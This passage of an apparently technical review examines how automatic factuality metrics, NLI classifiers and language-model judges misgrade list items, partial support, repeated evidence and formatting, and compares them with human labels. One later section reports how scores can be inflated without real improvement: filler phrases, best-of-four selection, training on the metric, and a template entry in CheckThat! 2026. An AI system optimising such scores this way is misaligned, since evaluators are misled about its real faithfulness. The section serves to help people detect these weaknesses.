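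Adding the response to the premise is worse, because the response then counts as evidence for itself. If the model's list says that the Alder Bridge has a footpath, a premise that includes the list will entail that claim even if the source doesn't support it. Metropolitansky and Larson could safely include the answer in the premise only because they were checking whether extracted claims matched the answer. A factuality metric should use the response to interpret an item but never as evidence for it, so the checker needs either a separate input for the response or instructions that explain the difference.

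A judge that is shown the whole response can still give a separate verdict on each item. The metric in *ListQA* compares a model's list with a reference list, not with a source. A program first pairs the items with the most words in common. A language-model judge then decides whether each pair matches, and any extra item counts as wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that judging whole lists at once agreed poorly with people, because the judge tended to accept a list if most of it looked plausible. Scores from the item-by-item method had a correlation of 0.965 with human scores on 571 answers.

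They don't give the corresponding figure for whole lists, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Their questions also specify exactly what each item should contain, so the items are easier to interpret than "A footpath". The result is still a reason to keep one verdict per item, even when the judge can see the full response.

### Measuring the effect of format alone

None of these studies scores the same claims both as prose and as a list. They show how fragments can mislead a metric, but not how much bullet points raise or lower an answer's score on average. A direct test would start with claims that people have checked against a source, half supported and half unsupported. The unsupported half should include claims whose words appear elsewhere in the source and claims that are true of a different subject, since these are most likely to be scored as supported when written as fragments.

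Each fact would then appear in all four forms from the earlier table, with the rest of the answer unchanged. People would judge it in place, to confirm that its meaning stayed the same. Comparing the metric's verdicts would separate the causes:

| Compare | With | To measure |
|---|---|---|
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. | It opened in 1932. | missing context |
| The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. | Alder Bridge: opened 1932 | unfamiliar form |
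| A list that a person has cut into items | The same list, cut automatically | segmentation |

The prose version has to use one sentence per fact. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the number of statements rather than the format. For example, the original Alder Bridge sentence scores 0 out of 1 under strict entailment, while the list scores 2 out of 3 even with perfect verdicts.

The results should list errors in each direction separately, because they can cancel out in the average score. If turning 150 supported and 150 unsupported facts into fragments made 15 supported facts fail and 15 unsupported ones pass, the average would stay the same even though 30 verdicts had changed. Running the same facts through each repair would show which of those 30 errors it fixes and how many new ones it introduces.

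## Whether language-model judges avoid these failures

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows a written prompt. For the Alder Bridge list, the prompt could contain the whole source, the whole response, and an instruction to grade each item as fully, partially or not supported. The judge could infer from the lead-in that "A footpath" is a claim about the bridge, and it could combine a date from one passage with the railway lines from another.

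Judges do return partial grades, but often for different statements than people would. Their verdicts also depend on the wording of the prompt, and some judges reject a statement that matches the source because the source conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### The first judges and what later models changed

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, introduced AttrScore, which labels a cited answer "attributable", "extrapolatory" (the reference doesn't contain enough information) or "contradictory". They chose these labels over full, partial and no support to show what kind of error had occurred. But these are essentially the three NLI labels renamed, so they don't separate partial support from irrelevance either.

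Yue and colleagues prompted several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and trained smaller ones. Many of the errors involved details that the judge had overlooked, such as numbers. In one of their examples, an answer gives German unemployment in 2020 as 4.31%, while the cited page gives 3.81%.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven datasets and reduced their labels to two. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, averaged an F1 score of 73.3 on four of the datasets and 78.9 on the other three. The released TRUE classifier scored 72.2 and 80.5, so the much larger model had no clear advantage. GPT-4 was also more lenient. On answers from AI search engines, it wrongly passed 19.5% of all claims and wrongly failed 8.5%, while TRUE's errors were almost evenly split (16.2% and 15.3%).

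Li and colleagues also examined over 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two thirds, the model missed a detail or failed to draw an inference that people make easily. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only an extract.

More recent judges catch most planted errors. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and cited web pages, after editing about 60% of the claims to make them wrong or irrelevant. The judges rejected nearly all claims that reversed a fact and about 86% of those that mixed true and false elements. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the page did support, so some of their success at catching errors comes from rejecting many claims in general.

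### Human and model agreement on partial support

Much of the evidence on three-grade judgements comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trains human assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. For each of 6,742 sentences, an assessor and GPT-4o independently graded how well the first cited passage supported the sentence. They chose the same grade for 56% of the sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences with each combination of grades.

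| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o graded 31% of the sentences higher than the assessor did and 13% lower. The assessor agreed with only a third of its "partial" grades, compared with two thirds of its "full" grades and three quarters of its "none" grades. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" when the passage had a similar theme but supported nothing in the sentence.

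TREC counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. On that scale, the assessors' grades average 0.53 and GPT-4o's grades average 0.64.

Some of the disagreements arose because assessors missed supporting text in the middle of a passage. Another person regraded 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. But these are one person's judgments, and they don't show that GPT-4o's "partial" grades were right, because that person marked half of the sample as fully supported while GPT-4o marked about half as partial.

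In a second set of 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the grade probably influenced them, so this figure isn't a good estimate of independent agreement.

The next year's study, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), found the same leniency in a different model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The model ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors did but gave nearly all of them higher scores. One system's citation precision was 0.84 according to the assessors and 0.95 according to the model. For another system, the assessors' figure was 0.41 and the model's was 0.68.

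Yet GPT-OSS 120B also rejected 47% of the supported claims in Leung and colleagues' test, the highest rate of the eight judges. The prompts may explain part of the difference. TREC's scale has a middle grade that earns half credit, whereas Leung and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict and told the judge to fail facts that were contradicted, missing or unverifiable. The texts and human labels also differed, so we can't tell how much the prompts contributed. Developers can't assume that a judge will be as strict in a new metric as it was in a published test.

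Language models sometimes give partial scores even when the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer. Leung and colleagues used six models to draft the correct labels, and a person settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. In 29% of those cases, at least one model had returned a score of 0.5.

Agreement can be much higher when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two people graded 70 pairs, each made up of a clinical claim and a verbatim quote. The judge matched one person on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, and the two people matched each other on 91.4%. Whenever the judge disagreed with a person, it gave the lower grade. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports agreement of 80% to 95% for three recent judges that only had to separate supported claims from unsupported ones. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that an annotator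 had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

Judges can also detect a problem but mislabel it. *GANDR* (2026), a system for writing legal answers, uses a judge with four labels, including partial support and miscitation. The judge flagged 87.5% of the claims that law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. But its exact label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time. In *LLMpedia* (2026), the least reliable label was "refuted", because the judge and the annotators often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. A metric can use such a judge to find doubtful statements, but a person should check the labels before anyone relies on them.

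### Two meanings of "partial"

In the TREC studies, a partly supported sentence contains some content that its passage doesn't support. When an answer is compared with a reference answer, "partial" can also mean that it leaves out some of the reference content. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) used the second meaning and tested how much the instructions matter. The table shows how often three judges correctly labelled answers containing half of the reference content as partial.

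| Instruction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims and check each one | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split the reference and check what the answer covers | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

Splitting the answer doesn't reveal omissions, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. But which instruction works best can depend on whether incomplete answers count as supported. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand and accepted nine incomplete answers as supported because everything in them was true. Under those labels the order reversed, with splitting the answer doing best with all three judges and splitting the reference doing worst, although the differences were only a few examples.

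A factuality prompt should check the answer's claims against the source, and a recall prompt should check the reference's claims against the answer. Both prompts also have to define "partial" the same way as the annotators whose labels will be used to test them.

### Divided and repeated evidence

A judge can combine evidence only if the prompt contains all of it. In both TREC studies, the judge received only the first passage that a sentence cited, so a sentence whose evidence was split between two passages could be rated "partial" at best. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once, but had the impression that it worked better with one at a time. A developer who replaces only a metric's classifier with a language-model judge may therefore find that the metric still fails to credit evidence that is split between passages.

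Repetition should do less harm when a judge reads the whole source and gives one verdict, because the metric no longer takes the highest of many separate scores. There is little direct evidence for this. Zhang added a sentence of filler to some answers, and separately added a sentence to the reference warning that some of its details might be irrelevant. Neither addition changed more than 10% of the verdicts, whereas swapping in the reference for a different question changed between 34% and 50% on one dataset. But adding one sentence is a mild test, and it doesn't show how a judge would handle a source that gives the opening date six times or contains dozens of sentences resembling an unsupported claim.

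### Format and length

Judges often prefer formatted text, but preferring an answer is different from deciding that a source supports it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (markup for headings, bullets and bold text) and one in plain prose, so the correct response was a tie. Other pairs contained an answer and a padded version nearly three times as long. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

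| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Readability doesn't seem to justify the judges' preference for markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

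These biases matter if a metric uses one overall rating, since a neat list could score higher than the same facts in a paragraph. Soumik didn't ask the judges about support, so the results don't show that a judge would mark the item "A footpath" as supported more often than "The Alder Bridge carries a footpath".

Zhang's results come closer to answering the question about fragments. Some of the test answers were bare lists of names from QAMPARI, and the judges had to decide whether each list was complete. When they saw the question and judged the list as a whole, all four models chose the right label more than 99% of the time. Judges can evidently interpret a bare name when the question is in the prompt, but these names were copied from the reference list, so the judges didn't have to infer anything from a prose source.

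Giving a language-model judge more context doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and the full response as well as the claim and its evidence, its verdicts didn't improve, and some combinations of these inputs made them worse. The researchers didn't report results for list items, which need the context most, and newer models may use context better.

### When the source conflicts with stored knowledge

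A judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge is supposed to compare each answer with the reference, so it should now accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon". The table shows accuracy on science questions, where half of the answers matched the reference.

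| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the wrong reference. The accuracy loss almost disappeared when the wrong reference was the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that stored knowledge caused the loss. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on these questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

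In a factuality metric, this could make a judge fail a supported statement when the source is outdated, fictional or wrong. The reverse error is also possible. If the Alder Bridge really had a footpath and were famous enough, a judge might pass the footpath claim even though the source doesn't mention it. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering with artificial references, so the size of the problem in summaries is unknown.

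GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so at least one newer model has largely overcome the problem in this test. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models might make the problem worse and cites GPT-5.2, but its evidence about that model comes from other tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some human assessors also relied on memory, marking sentences as fully supported when the passage contained no support.

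### Cost and repeatability

The 400-fold price gap between GPT-4 and MiniCheck dates from 2024, and a judge's price now depends heavily on the model. At June 2026 prices, the most expensive of Leung and colleagues' eight judges, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, GPT-OSS 120B. The more expensive judges didn't give clearly better verdicts on support, since the confidence intervals for all eight overlapped.

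By Soumik's figures, comparing two answers with two calls to the judge cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those rates, 100,000 verdicts (10,000 answers of ten sentences each) would cost roughly $100 with Gemini or $1,500 with Claude. Checking three subclaims per sentence in separate calls would triple the cost, and long sources would raise it further. A developer can run a small classifier on their own hardware, which still uses computing power but avoids a charge for each call.

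A fixed classifier gives practically the same score for the same input each time. A language-model judge's answer can vary between runs, and a provider can change the model without changing its name. Zhang, for example, couldn't establish which exact versions had produced the verdicts and had no record of the settings that control randomness in the main runs, so nobody could repeat that experiment exactly. An open-weight judge removes the risk of a silent update if the developer keeps the same copy and settings.

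A common response to disagreement between judges is to use several at once, which Leung and colleagues suggest to reduce noise. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) objects that each judge has its own threshold for support, and that averaging the thresholds doesn't show which one is right. A vote can make verdicts more stable, but they will still be too strict if most of the judges are. The paper's alternative is to measure the judges' errors against examples with known correct labels.

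### Where a small classifier is still the sensible choice

Some new metrics combine the two approaches. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) evaluate summaries of telephone conversations by having GPT-4o extract the facts and a small NLI classifier check them. They chose the classifier because it is accurate and needs little computing power, and the list of verdicts shows users which facts failed. They also point out that FineSurE, a judge-based metric, didn't give summaries a perfect faithfulness score even when it checked them against facts extracted from the same summaries.

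But their classifier still has the old weaknesses. They tested it on statements about conversations, first with a relevant excerpt as the premise and then by searching the whole conversation for the best match:

| Evidence and threshold | Supported statements passed | Unsupported statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant excerpt, 0.90 | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Whole conversation, 0.90 | 92.2% | 39.7% |
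| Whole conversation, 0.98 | 85.0% | 61.4% |

Searching the whole conversation gave the classifier more chances to find a false match, and at the lower threshold it passed most of the unsupported statements. Sung and colleagues kept that threshold because they cared more about recognising supported facts. The test data contained some labelling mistakes, so the figures are approximate.

A small classifier is a reasonable choice when each statement makes one claim and a short, known passage should be enough to check it. It is especially useful for checking millions of statements, for confidential text that can't leave an organisation's computers, and for benchmarks that must give the same score next year. It is a poor choice for bare list items, for long sentences with several claims, and for statements whose evidence is spread across passages.

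A developer can also run the classifier first and send only the difficult cases to a judge. Sending a fifth of the statements to the judge, rather than all of them, cuts the cost of judging by about 80%. A classifier can be confidently wrong about a partly supported sentence, so lists and sentences with several claims should go to the judge whatever their score, along with statements that have middling scores. A person should also check a random sample of the statements that the classifier passed with high confidence.

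## How the errors distort comparisons, and how to test for them

A metric that makes mistakes can still compare two systems fairly if it makes the same mistakes on both. But the failures described so far depend on how a system writes, so two systems that are equally faithful to their sources can get very different scores.

### A gap that the metric creates

Suppose that one system answers in prose and another in bullet points, and that the sources support 80% of the statements from each. The metric passes 20% of unsupported statements in either format. It passes 90% of supported prose statements but only 70% of supported list items. All of these numbers are invented. If $p$ is the share of statements that the source supports, $t$ the share of supported statements that pass, and $f$ the share of unsupported statements that pass, the system's score $q$ is

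$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

| | Prose system | List system |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statements ($p$) | 80% | 80% |
| Supported statements that pass ($t$) | 90% | 70% |
| Unsupported statements that pass ($f$) | 20% | 20% |
| Score ($q$) | 0.72 + 0.04 = 76% | 0.56 + 0.04 = 60% |

The prose system appears to be 16 points better. Even if the source supported everything in the lists, the list system would score only 70% and still rank second. Testing more answers would only make the wrong scores more precise.

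If the developer knows $t$ and $f$, they can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

This gives $(0.76 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 80\%$ for the prose system and $(0.60 - 0.20)/(0.70 - 0.20) = 80\%$ for the list system. But the correction needs separate error rates for each format. If the developer measured $t$ on an even mixture of prose and lists, they would get $t = 80\%$ and use it for both systems. The corrected scores would then be 93% and 67%, widening the false gap from 16 points to 27.

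### Five metrics on the same statements

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked for such distortions in real data. They tested three MiniCheck models and two language-model judges, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, on 11 datasets with human labels. They split one dataset into its four task types, so they reported results for 14 datasets.

The two best metrics were GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, with average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different statements. On five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that either one flagged as unsupported. A developer studying a system's errors would therefore see a different set of errors depending on which metric they used.

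Similar accuracy can also hide opposite mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported statements and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B the two rates were nearly reversed.

These differences also affect the scores of whole systems. The table shows three estimates for one system that summarised dialogues. The two metrics had almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset (68.5% and 68.8%).

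| Judged by | Unsupported sentences | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

The estimates are further apart for whole summaries because a single flagged sentence makes the whole summary count as unfaithful.

A metric's error rate can also differ between systems. On one set of question-answering tasks, human annotators marked 0.6% of GPT-4's statements and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's as unsupported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 4.3% and 26.2%, which turned a gap of 3 points into one of about 22. Judged against the human labels, it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of GPT-4's supported statements, but at least 23% of Llama's, even if it caught every real error. Some of the extra flags may be real errors that the annotators forgave, as the *Averaging Bias* study found in other datasets, but the metric's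 score still isn't comparable with the human one.

Godbole and Jia also checked whether the metrics found significant differences between the same pairs of systems as the human labels did. On average, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. Their mistakes were to miss real differences or to find ones that the labels didn't show, and neither metric reversed a significant difference. This is a limited test of ranking because each dataset had at most six systems, many of them similar.

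### Copied wording and distant evidence

The metrics' errors depended partly on how much of the source's wording a statement copied, which Godbole and Jia measured as the share of the statement's two-word sequences that also appear in the source. When this share was high, the metrics often missed unsupported statements, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. When it was low, they rejected more of the supported statements. A system that copies sentences and changes one detail can therefore get an undeserved advantage over one that accurately paraphrases the source.

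Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found further evidence of this dependence. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels using only surface features such as word overlap. They then tested six metrics, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, and all six did worse on the summaries that the classifier had confidently mislabeled.

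The distance between pieces of evidence also matters. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on full documents and on the same documents split into 500-token chunks, keeping the best result from any chunk. On the longer documents in WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset, chunking lowered the pass rate for supported claims from 84.4% to 63.3% and raised the rejection rate for unsupported claims from 86.5% to 90.6%.

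They also found a cheap way to identify the claims most at risk. For a claim $c$ and a document $d$ with chunks $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(K)}$, let $R(d, c)$ be the share of the claim's two-word sequences that appear in the document. The measure is

$$R(d, c) - \max_{k}\, R(d^{(k)}, c)$$

A positive value means that no single chunk contains all the matching wording. On eight of the 11 datasets with long enough documents, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of such claims. The opposite change always affected less than 5%. Developers can use this measure to choose claims to check by hand, although it will miss evidence that is split across chunks if the claim paraphrases it.

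### Correcting a system's score

A practical weakness of the correction formula is that error rates measured on one system may not apply to another. Godbole and Jia tested for this using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's verdicts on answers from six systems. They measured the metric's error rates on one system, used them to correct the estimates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn.

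They also tried two other ways of setting the threshold. One made the estimated share of unsupported statements match the human labels as closely as possible, and the other maximised balanced accuracy. The table shows how far the estimates were from the human-labelled shares, in percentage points, averaged over the systems that weren't used for calibration.

| Task | No change | Correction formula | Threshold that matches the labelled share | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
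|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Question answering | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula helped on only one of the four tasks. It did worst when the calibration system made very few errors. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's statements were unsupported, which left very few examples for estimating $f$. Calibrating on GPT-3.5 raised the average error from 4.5 points to 65.6. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate.

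Matching the labelled share worked on all four tasks, while maximising balanced accuracy made every estimate worse, probably because balanced accuracy weights the false-alarm rate and the missed-error rate equally even when most statements are supported. If 95% of statements are supported, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 0.95 points to the estimated share of unsupported statements, while a one-point rise in the missed-error rate subtracts only 0.05 points.

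With the matching threshold, false alarms and missed errors cancel in the total, so the total can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The threshold is therefore suitable for estimating how often a system makes unsupported statements, but not for deciding which statements to show a user.

### Answers selected or written to score well

A metric becomes less trustworthy when someone uses it to choose between answers. In one experiment with ALCE, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. People also judged a sample of the answers with and without this selection.

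| Citation recall | One answer | Best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, automatic | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| ASQA, people | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5, automatic | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| ELI5, people | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

The selected answers were better, but on ASQA the human score rose only about half as much as the automatic score. Without selection, the two scores were within a point of each other, so comparing them only on unselected answers would have made the metric look more reliable than it was after selection.

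Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours good answers, but also answers that the metric wrongly passed. Suppose a system writes four one-sentence answers, all unsupported, and the metric passes each with probability 0.2. If the metric's errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%.

Training on a metric has a similar risk. Ye and colleagues trained summarisers to favour outputs that scored higher on both SummaC-Conv and a similarity metric. For BART, an older summarisation model, the average AlignScore on one-sentence news summaries rose from 61.9 to 86.6. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of each trained model's summaries with its baseline's. Across four models and two datasets, the trained version won more than half of the comparisons in only one of eight cases. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose more detailed summaries,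 whereas the trained models left out some details to avoid errors.

This is a reason to report a measure of coverage alongside the factuality score. The factuality gains may still be real, since a summary that says less can be more faithful.

### Raising the score without adding information

Ramprasad and Wallace showed that adding text with no factual content can raise a summary's score. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries, and wrote a sentence claiming that the summary entails information in the document. When these texts replaced the real summaries, they scored over 0.2 points higher on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. When added to the end of a real summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors did.

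In one hand-picked example, a MiniCheck score rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after the addition. Averaging the original score with a near-perfect score for the new text would give about the same result. In another, an AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Averaging alone can't explain that rise, because the mean of 0.33 and a perfect 1 is only 0.67.

Ramprasad and Wallace also appended random sentences from the source to summaries that contained errors. This raised the scores from most of the metrics by at least as much as correcting the errors did, even though the errors were still there. GPT-4o-mini was much less sensitive to both kinds of addition. Ramprasad and Wallace suggest using LLM judges like it where reliability matters, but warn that these judges may rely on stored knowledge instead of the source.

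Metrics can also reward systems for imitating a reference text. CheckThat! 2026, a fact-checking competition, asked systems to write articles about a claim using evidence from web pages. The score averaged four measures. One used an NLI model to compare three-sentence chunks of each article with chunks of a human-written article. Two others used a small language-model judge to measure citation precision and recall, and the last measured how many of the web pages the article cited.

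Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the entry that finished second of 11, which filled in fixed templates instead of having a language model write the article. Putting "According to" and the website's name before each quoted sentence raised the overall score by 0.020 on 3,372 validation examples. Full drafts by an 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.026 lower than the basic template, although this comparison used only 29 examples. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that the NLI measure gives higher scores to text that resembles the reference articles in style, regardless of whether the facts match.

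That conclusion is plausible but stronger than their evidence. The "According to" wording raised the NLI measure by only 0.010, and most of the overall gain came from citation precision and recall. Style also didn't decide the competition, because the winning entry had a lower NLI score than the organisers' baseline. The template entry does show that a system can score well on these measures without writing well. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that the entry doesn't produce the fluent articles fact-checkers need.

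They also used the competition's own citation judge to choose which sentence to quote from each web page, which raised the basic template's overall score by 0.015. As with ALCE's reranking, measuring how much of the improvement was real would require an evaluator other than that judge.

### A score that misses the most common error

A metric can correlate with overall human ratings and still miss the most important error. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used a small NLI model to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three language models. The trial record was the premise, each summary sentence was a hypothesis, and the main score was the average entailment probability.

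One annotator also rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The entailment score had a correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's combined ratings, the highest of the three NLI scores tested, but its correlation with the rating for unsupported claims was −0.06, effectively zero.

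Williams explains that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score if it doesn't contradict the trial record. But a correct NLI model would label such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment score, so the result suggests a problem with this classifier or how it was used, not with defining factuality as entailment. The classifier seems to have given low scores to many supported sentences too, since the average was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the language model. Averaging over sentences could also hide one invented claim among several accurate ones.

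With only 51 summaries and one annotator, both correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.30 figure runs from 0.03 to 0.53.

The study then used the same metric to test whether giving the language models relevant research abstracts made their summaries more faithful. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, and the change was highly significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in style that raises the score. People would need to compare the summaries written with and without the abstracts to establish that unsupported claims had become less common.

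### Testing with matched pairs

A developer can look for these problems by changing one thing at a time and comparing the scores. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that benchmarks include several edited versions of each summary, some with factual changes and others with harmless ones. Three kinds of edit cover the failures described here:

| Edit | Expected change | What a failure shows | Part to repair |
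|---|---|---|---|
| Add one unsupported detail to a supported sentence | The verdict on the sentence changes from supported to unsupported | The metric overlooks partial support | The splitter, classifier or aggregation rule, depending on where the detail was lost |
| Duplicate a source passage | No verdict changes, and recall stays the same | The score depends on repetition | The search for evidence, the citation test or the count of distinct facts |
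| Turn prose into a list | Each fact keeps its verdict | The score depends on format | The splitter, the step that restores context or the classifier |

One test adds an unsupported detail to a supported sentence. For example, the source may support "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932 and carries two railway lines" but not the addition "and a footpath". The addition should lower a strict score from 1 to 0 and a mean over subclaims from 1 to 2/3. A control version adds a detail the source does support, such as the bridge's length, and should still score 1. If both versions lose points, the metric may be penalising longer sentences instead of detecting the error.

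When the score doesn't fall as expected, the intermediate results show why. If no subclaim mentions the footpath, the splitter dropped it. If the subclaim exists but passes, the classifier needs more training examples in which the source is on topic but insufficient. If the subclaim fails and the sentence still passes, the aggregation rule or its threshold is too lenient.

One way to test the effect of redundant content is to duplicate a passage at the end of the source, where the copy won't change how the metric splits the earlier text. The test should include supported and unsupported statements, and both exact and reworded copies, since rewording gives the classifier another chance to make a false match.

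If a supported statement starts to fail, the metric may no longer be retrieving all the evidence it needs. If an unsupported one starts to pass, the cause may be the threshold or the number of comparisons. A citation test can have the answer cite both copies. The number of surplus citations should rise by one, but a test of whether each citation supports something shouldn't mark either copy as irrelevant. A recall test can duplicate a sentence in the reference answer, which should leave the number of distinct facts unchanged.

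**Turning prose into a list** tests whether the format changes the metric's results. The prose version has one sentence per fact, and the list version turns each sentence into an item under a lead-in that names the subject. The metric should find the same number of statements in both versions, apart from any claim in the lead-in. If it doesn't, the splitter needs to be fixed first. If the number is right but the verdicts change, the items can be rewritten by hand as full sentences and tested again. If the verdicts then return to normal, the likely cause is missing context or unfamiliar form. The unsupported facts in the test should include the misleading kind described earlier, such as a footpath that the source places by the river.

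A person should check that every edit has the intended effect on the facts. In the stress test on long documents, some rewrites that were supposed to preserve the meaning reversed it. The pairs should also resemble the application's real texts, because a metric that handles short sentences about bridges may fail on medical records.

Evaluators should count changes in each direction separately. A small test can rule out only high failure rates. If none of 100 independent pairs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

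### Checking real outputs by hand

Matched pairs show which errors a metric can make, but not how often they occur in real answers. To measure that, people need to check a sample of answers from every system being compared. Godbole and Jia recommend this for any claim that one system makes fewer unsupported statements than another.

The metric can make this check more efficient even if its verdicts are unreliable. For the invented list system, the metric passed 60% of the statements and failed 40%. Suppose that a person checks a random 100 from each group and finds that the source supports 93 of the passed statements and 60 of the failed ones. The estimated share of supported statements is

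$$0.60 \times 0.93 + 0.40 \times 0.60 \approx 80\%$$

This gives the right answer without assuming that the metric has the same error rates for other systems. The 95% margin of error is about ±5 points if the statements are independent. Statements from the same answer often share errors, so the sample should include only one or two from each answer.

The reviewers should judge each subclaim separately, before seeing the metric's verdict. Some of the sample should come from cases that metrics are known to handle poorly, including list items, near-copies of the source, heavy paraphrases and statements whose evidence is spread across passages. Extra cases like these help find errors, but their results should be reported separately or weighted appropriately so that they don't distort the overall estimate.

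A published comparison should then report, for each system and format, the share of supported statements that failed and the share of unsupported statements that passed. For the two invented systems, the metric wrongly fails 10% of supported prose statements and 30% of supported list items. Reporting these rates would let readers see that the 16-point gap may come from the metric.
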